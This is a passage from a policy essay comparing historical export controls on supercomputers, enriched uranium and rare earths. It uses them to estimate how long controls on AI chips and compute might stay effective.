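A machine was harder to track if it was small, was sold through dealers, and let its owner add processors without calling the manufacturer. A price under half a million dollars also made tracking harder, because a university department could often buy such a machine without special approval. Companies told the researchers that they began to lose track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Goodman and his co-authors assumed that a machine became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once second-hand ones were circulating.

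They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

Military uses of computers set the upper bound. One group of research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational tasks, including detailed weather forecasts for military use, started at about 10,000. In 1995 a limit of 6,000 would have been enforceable and would have covered both groups. By 1997 no control would be able to cover the easiest of the research tasks, and by 2000 the same would be true of the easiest operational tasks.

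Many important tasks could already be done on computers too slow to fall under the export controls. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, which was below even the 1994 limit.

### Ordinary processors overtake the limits

Supercomputer makers undermined the controls when they began building their machines from large numbers of workstation chips, such as the Digital Equipment Corporation processor in Cray's T3D. They switched because developing a new processor cost billions of dollars, and only the markets for personal computers and workstations were big enough to repay that.

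India imported a Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau in 1986, but the safeguards attached to the sale kept other Indian scientists from using it. They built their own machines from commercial processors that anyone could buy, and by 1995 more than 30 of their Param systems were running in India and abroad, including in Russia.

Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues mostly left clusters out of their lower bound, because the links between machines were slow and many military problems need constant communication. That was no longer reasonable by 2000, when the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit at the time was 28,000 MTOPS. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told the auditors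 that clusters were harder to run than to build, but that people in China and India had the skill to build them.

GAO called the whole system "ineffective", though two years earlier it had been much less willing to give up on controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the Stanford study for offering no data to show that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and for never estimating what tracking them would cost. American companies and their subsidiaries still dominated sales abroad, and their few rivals in Japan, Germany and Britain worked under similar export rules. The best machines China was confirmed to have built itself reached about 2,500 MTOPS, and one American official believed that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000.

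Both sides were partly right. In 1998, a country that wanted a single powerful machine with a manufacturer's support still had few places to buy one, but it had less and less need for such a machine. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than in the past. On this evidence, sometime between 1995 and 2000 the control stopped protecting most of what it was meant to protect.

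Some of the decline came from policy choices. Computer makers lobbied for higher limits, and the government sometimes raised them faster than the technology improved. It set the 190,000 limit in 2002 because it expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to become common. According to IT World Canada, GAO later found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a system, and GAO called the decision "analytically weak". The 13-month doubling time therefore somewhat overstates how fast the hardware improved.

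### What Washington did with the time

The controls did make some purchases harder. During the Cold War, hostile countries rarely acquired and used Western supercomputers in secret, according to Goodman and colleagues. After the limits rose in 1996, enforcement relied more on exporters to check their own customers. The government approved 395 licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. In that period a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 IBM computers without a licence, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun computer was found at a Chinese military research institute in 1997 and was returned to the United States.

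Inspectors could visit a computer after delivery, but GAO noted that a visit showed only where the machine was, not what its owner ran on it. China allowed no visits until 1998. By January 2002 the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, some of them for computers that no longer needed a licence.

The United States also used the years to stay ahead, and federal spending on high-performance computing reached $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2000. But it did little to prepare for other countries having the same machines. When President Clinton raised the limit in August 2000, his report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers below the new level, according to GAO. Nobody had worked out which countries could use such computers for which purposes. GAO recommended that the Defense Department identify countermeasures. The department replied that reviews were already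 under way, but provided no evidence of them when GAO asked.

The scale requirement was the first of the three conditions to fail, because a few ordinary machines could now do a job that had once needed a supercomputer. The control had never needed a shortage, since manufacturers were eager to sell more machines than the rules allowed. Supplier concentration outlasted the control, as American firms and their licensees still designed nearly all of the processors in clusters worldwide, but it did not help once the scale requirement had failed.

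By the Stanford tests, a single AI chip is already uncontrollable because it is small, costs far less than half a million dollars and sells in the millions. A cluster of 40,000 chips is easier to control because it is hard to hide and usually needs the manufacturer's help. In the 1990s, Goodman and colleagues similarly expected that anyone could soon match all but the world's 250 or so most powerful installations, which would stay controllable for at least two more years. Controls on the most powerful systems lasted longer than controls on any particular use.

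### Uranium, where institutions took over from scarcity

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons through a scarce material failed quickly. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy up the world's uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. But uranium was more common than he had believed. The Soviet Union found ore on its own territory and in eastern Europe, and it tested a bomb in August 1949.

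Enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the form that sustains a chain reaction, remained difficult and expensive. Governments built three kinds of institution around enrichment.

Inspections came first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks a country's records of nuclear material against its own inspectors' measurements. These checks make it harder to secretly divert material from a declared plant, so other governments may get a warning before a country has enough for a weapon.

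The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave countries a reason to let inspectors in. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. Under the treaty, a refusal to cooperate is also itself a warning sign.

Supplier agreements dealt with the growing number of companies that could sell the equipment. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on what to restrict and under what conditions to sell. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the group's list. No single company could keep this equipment from a buyer, so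 the group tries to get dozens of them to follow the same restrictions.

Each of these institutions has failed at times. Abdul Qadeer Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold equipment or designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed its inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a large enrichment programme it had hidden. The IAEA then sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites, which it began to get in 1997. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in 2015, exceeded them after the United States abandoned the agreement, and lost its main enrichment sites to Israeli and American bombing in June 2025.

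Even so, nuclear weapons spread far less than people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to say how much controls on material contributed. American security guarantees and threats also persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes, and many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one.

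Control over nuclear supplies has been usable for about half a century. Uranium stopped being scarce within about five years, and supply became less concentrated from the 1970s. The need for large facilities has lasted best, because making a bomb still takes an industrial plant, although modern plants are smaller and easier to hide than the first ones. Governments used the time to build institutions, but slowly and mostly in response to failures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first bomb.

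### Is compute like uranium?

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and AI. Miners and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or weapons material. For AI, the matching steps are making the chips and training models on them. Both processes are long and expensive, and a regulator can measure how far someone has gone in either one. They find the comparison encouraging but imperfect, and they raise serious caveats.

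| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for the feared use | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as algorithms improve | Uranium |
| Number of suppliers | Many for most equipment | One at some steps | Chips |
| Detection at a border | Gives off radiation | Look like other electronics | Uranium |
| Legitimate users | Mainly power companies and laboratories | Thousands of businesses | Uranium |
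| Useful life | Lasts indefinitely | Perhaps five years | Chips |
| Copying the result | Each bomb needs new material | A model's parameters copy almost for free | Uranium |

The first row matters most for how long a control can last. The minimum amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1945, so inspectors have had a stable quantity to watch for. If the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, it falls about 33,000-fold in ten years. If a chip inspectorate took as long to set up as the nuclear one, almost any company could reach the capability it was created to control by the time it began work.

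The ease of copying AI models is nearly as serious a problem. Sastry and colleagues observe that published knowledge about weapon design has seldom been enough to build a bomb, because the material is hard to obtain. A leaked or published model has no such barrier. They conclude that governments should act before powerful models are widely available, instead of waiting for crises as they did with nuclear technology.

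They also note that the analogy wrongly matches chips with uranium. A chip processes data, so it corresponds to a machine in an enrichment plant. This limits what data centre inspectors can borrow from the IAEA, whose inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant and notice if some is missing. A data centre takes in electricity and data and produces files, so inspectors have no such balance to check.

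Chips are also easier to control in some ways. Hardly any nuclear equipment comes from a supplier as dominant as ASML, and unlike enriched uranium, chips wear out. The nuclear case supports the claim that governments can police a dual-use technology for decades, but it gives much less support to the idea that compute would stay hard to get for that long.

### Rare earths, where the shortage ended and the chokepoint stayed

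Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders. Deposits are fairly common, but separating the metals from one another is difficult and polluting. By 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply. That year it cut its export quota by 40 per cent, to about 30,000 tonnes.

In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, and Japanese importers then reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo, and Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz found little sign of one when they examined Japan's trade records in 2023. Buyers panicked anyway, and prices outside China rose sharply.

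| Average export price per kilogram | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium oxide (polishing, catalysts) | about $4 | about $100 | about $3 |
| Neodymium oxide (magnets) | about $19 | about $230 | about $50 |
| Dysprosium oxide (heat-resistant magnets) | about $115 | about $1,450 | about $280 |

Rare earth prices peaked in mid-2011 and had fallen steeply by the end of 2012. Users found substitutes or used less, smugglers evaded China's quotas, and new mines opened. Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian company that began refining in Malaysia. An American firm, Molycorp, reopened a mine at Mountain Pass in California. The United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against China at the World Trade Organization, and China dropped its quotas in January 2015.

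The fall in prices then hurt the new suppliers more than it hurt China. Molycorp went bankrupt in June 2015. Its Mountain Pass mine reopened a few years later under new owners, who for years shipped most of what they mined to China for refining. China's share of mining had fallen to about 70 per cent by 2024, but it still refined roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and made an even larger share of the strongest magnets.

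China strengthened its position in the intervening years by merging its producers into a few large state-controlled groups, expanding its magnet industry and, in 2020, passing an export control law. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for separating rare earths and making magnets from them, which made it harder for rivals to catch up.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. The price of dysprosium, one of the seven, tripled in Europe to around $850 a kilogram, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it ran out of magnets. In October China announced much wider rules, some of them covering goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. It suspended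 these for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month. In exchange, Washington loosened its own export controls by suspending a rule that extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The shortage of rare earths ended first, while the concentration of refining lasted at least 13 years longer. Users needed only small amounts throughout, since a motor contains little of these metals, and this helped them get through the first shortage. In July 2025 the Pentagon tried to prevent a repeat of Molycorp's failure by buying a stake in the company that now runs Mountain Pass and guaranteeing it a minimum price of almost twice the market rate for ten years.

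### How much can three cases tell us?

Even the length of each control depends on when one starts and stops the clock.

| Control | Shortest reasonable answer | Longest reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast computers | 5 months (the limit of August 2000) | 45 years (CoCom, 1949–94) |
| Uranium | 5 years (the attempt to corner ore, 1944–49) | Over 50 years (supplier agreements since the 1970s) |
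| Rare earths | About 1 year (quota cut to peak price, 2010–11) | 15 years or more (first squeeze to second, 2010–25) |

No average of these numbers would be a sensible forecast for compute. Suppose the three controls were random draws from all the strategic controls in history, and everyone agreed on how to measure them. The chance that a fourth would last longer than the shortest and less long than the longest would still be only

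(3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 50 per cent.

These cases are also not a random sample. People remember the nuclear regime because it lasted and the rare earth squeeze because it was dramatic, while a control that failed within weeks leaves little record. Some of these controls also ended for political reasons before economic pressure could end them. CoCom closed in 1994 largely because its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member make its own export decisions.

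These cases are better evidence of why controls end than of when they end. The rare earth episodes show that a shortage can end before new suppliers are securely established, and that low prices can then drive those suppliers out. The computer controls show that a few countries can dominate supply and still lose control once buyers need less of the good. The computer case is more relevant to AI because the products and some of the rules are so similar, and because the compute needed for a given capability is falling at least as fast as the old limits rose. However, it is only one case, and unlike some AI data centers, the computers in it did not need their own power stations.
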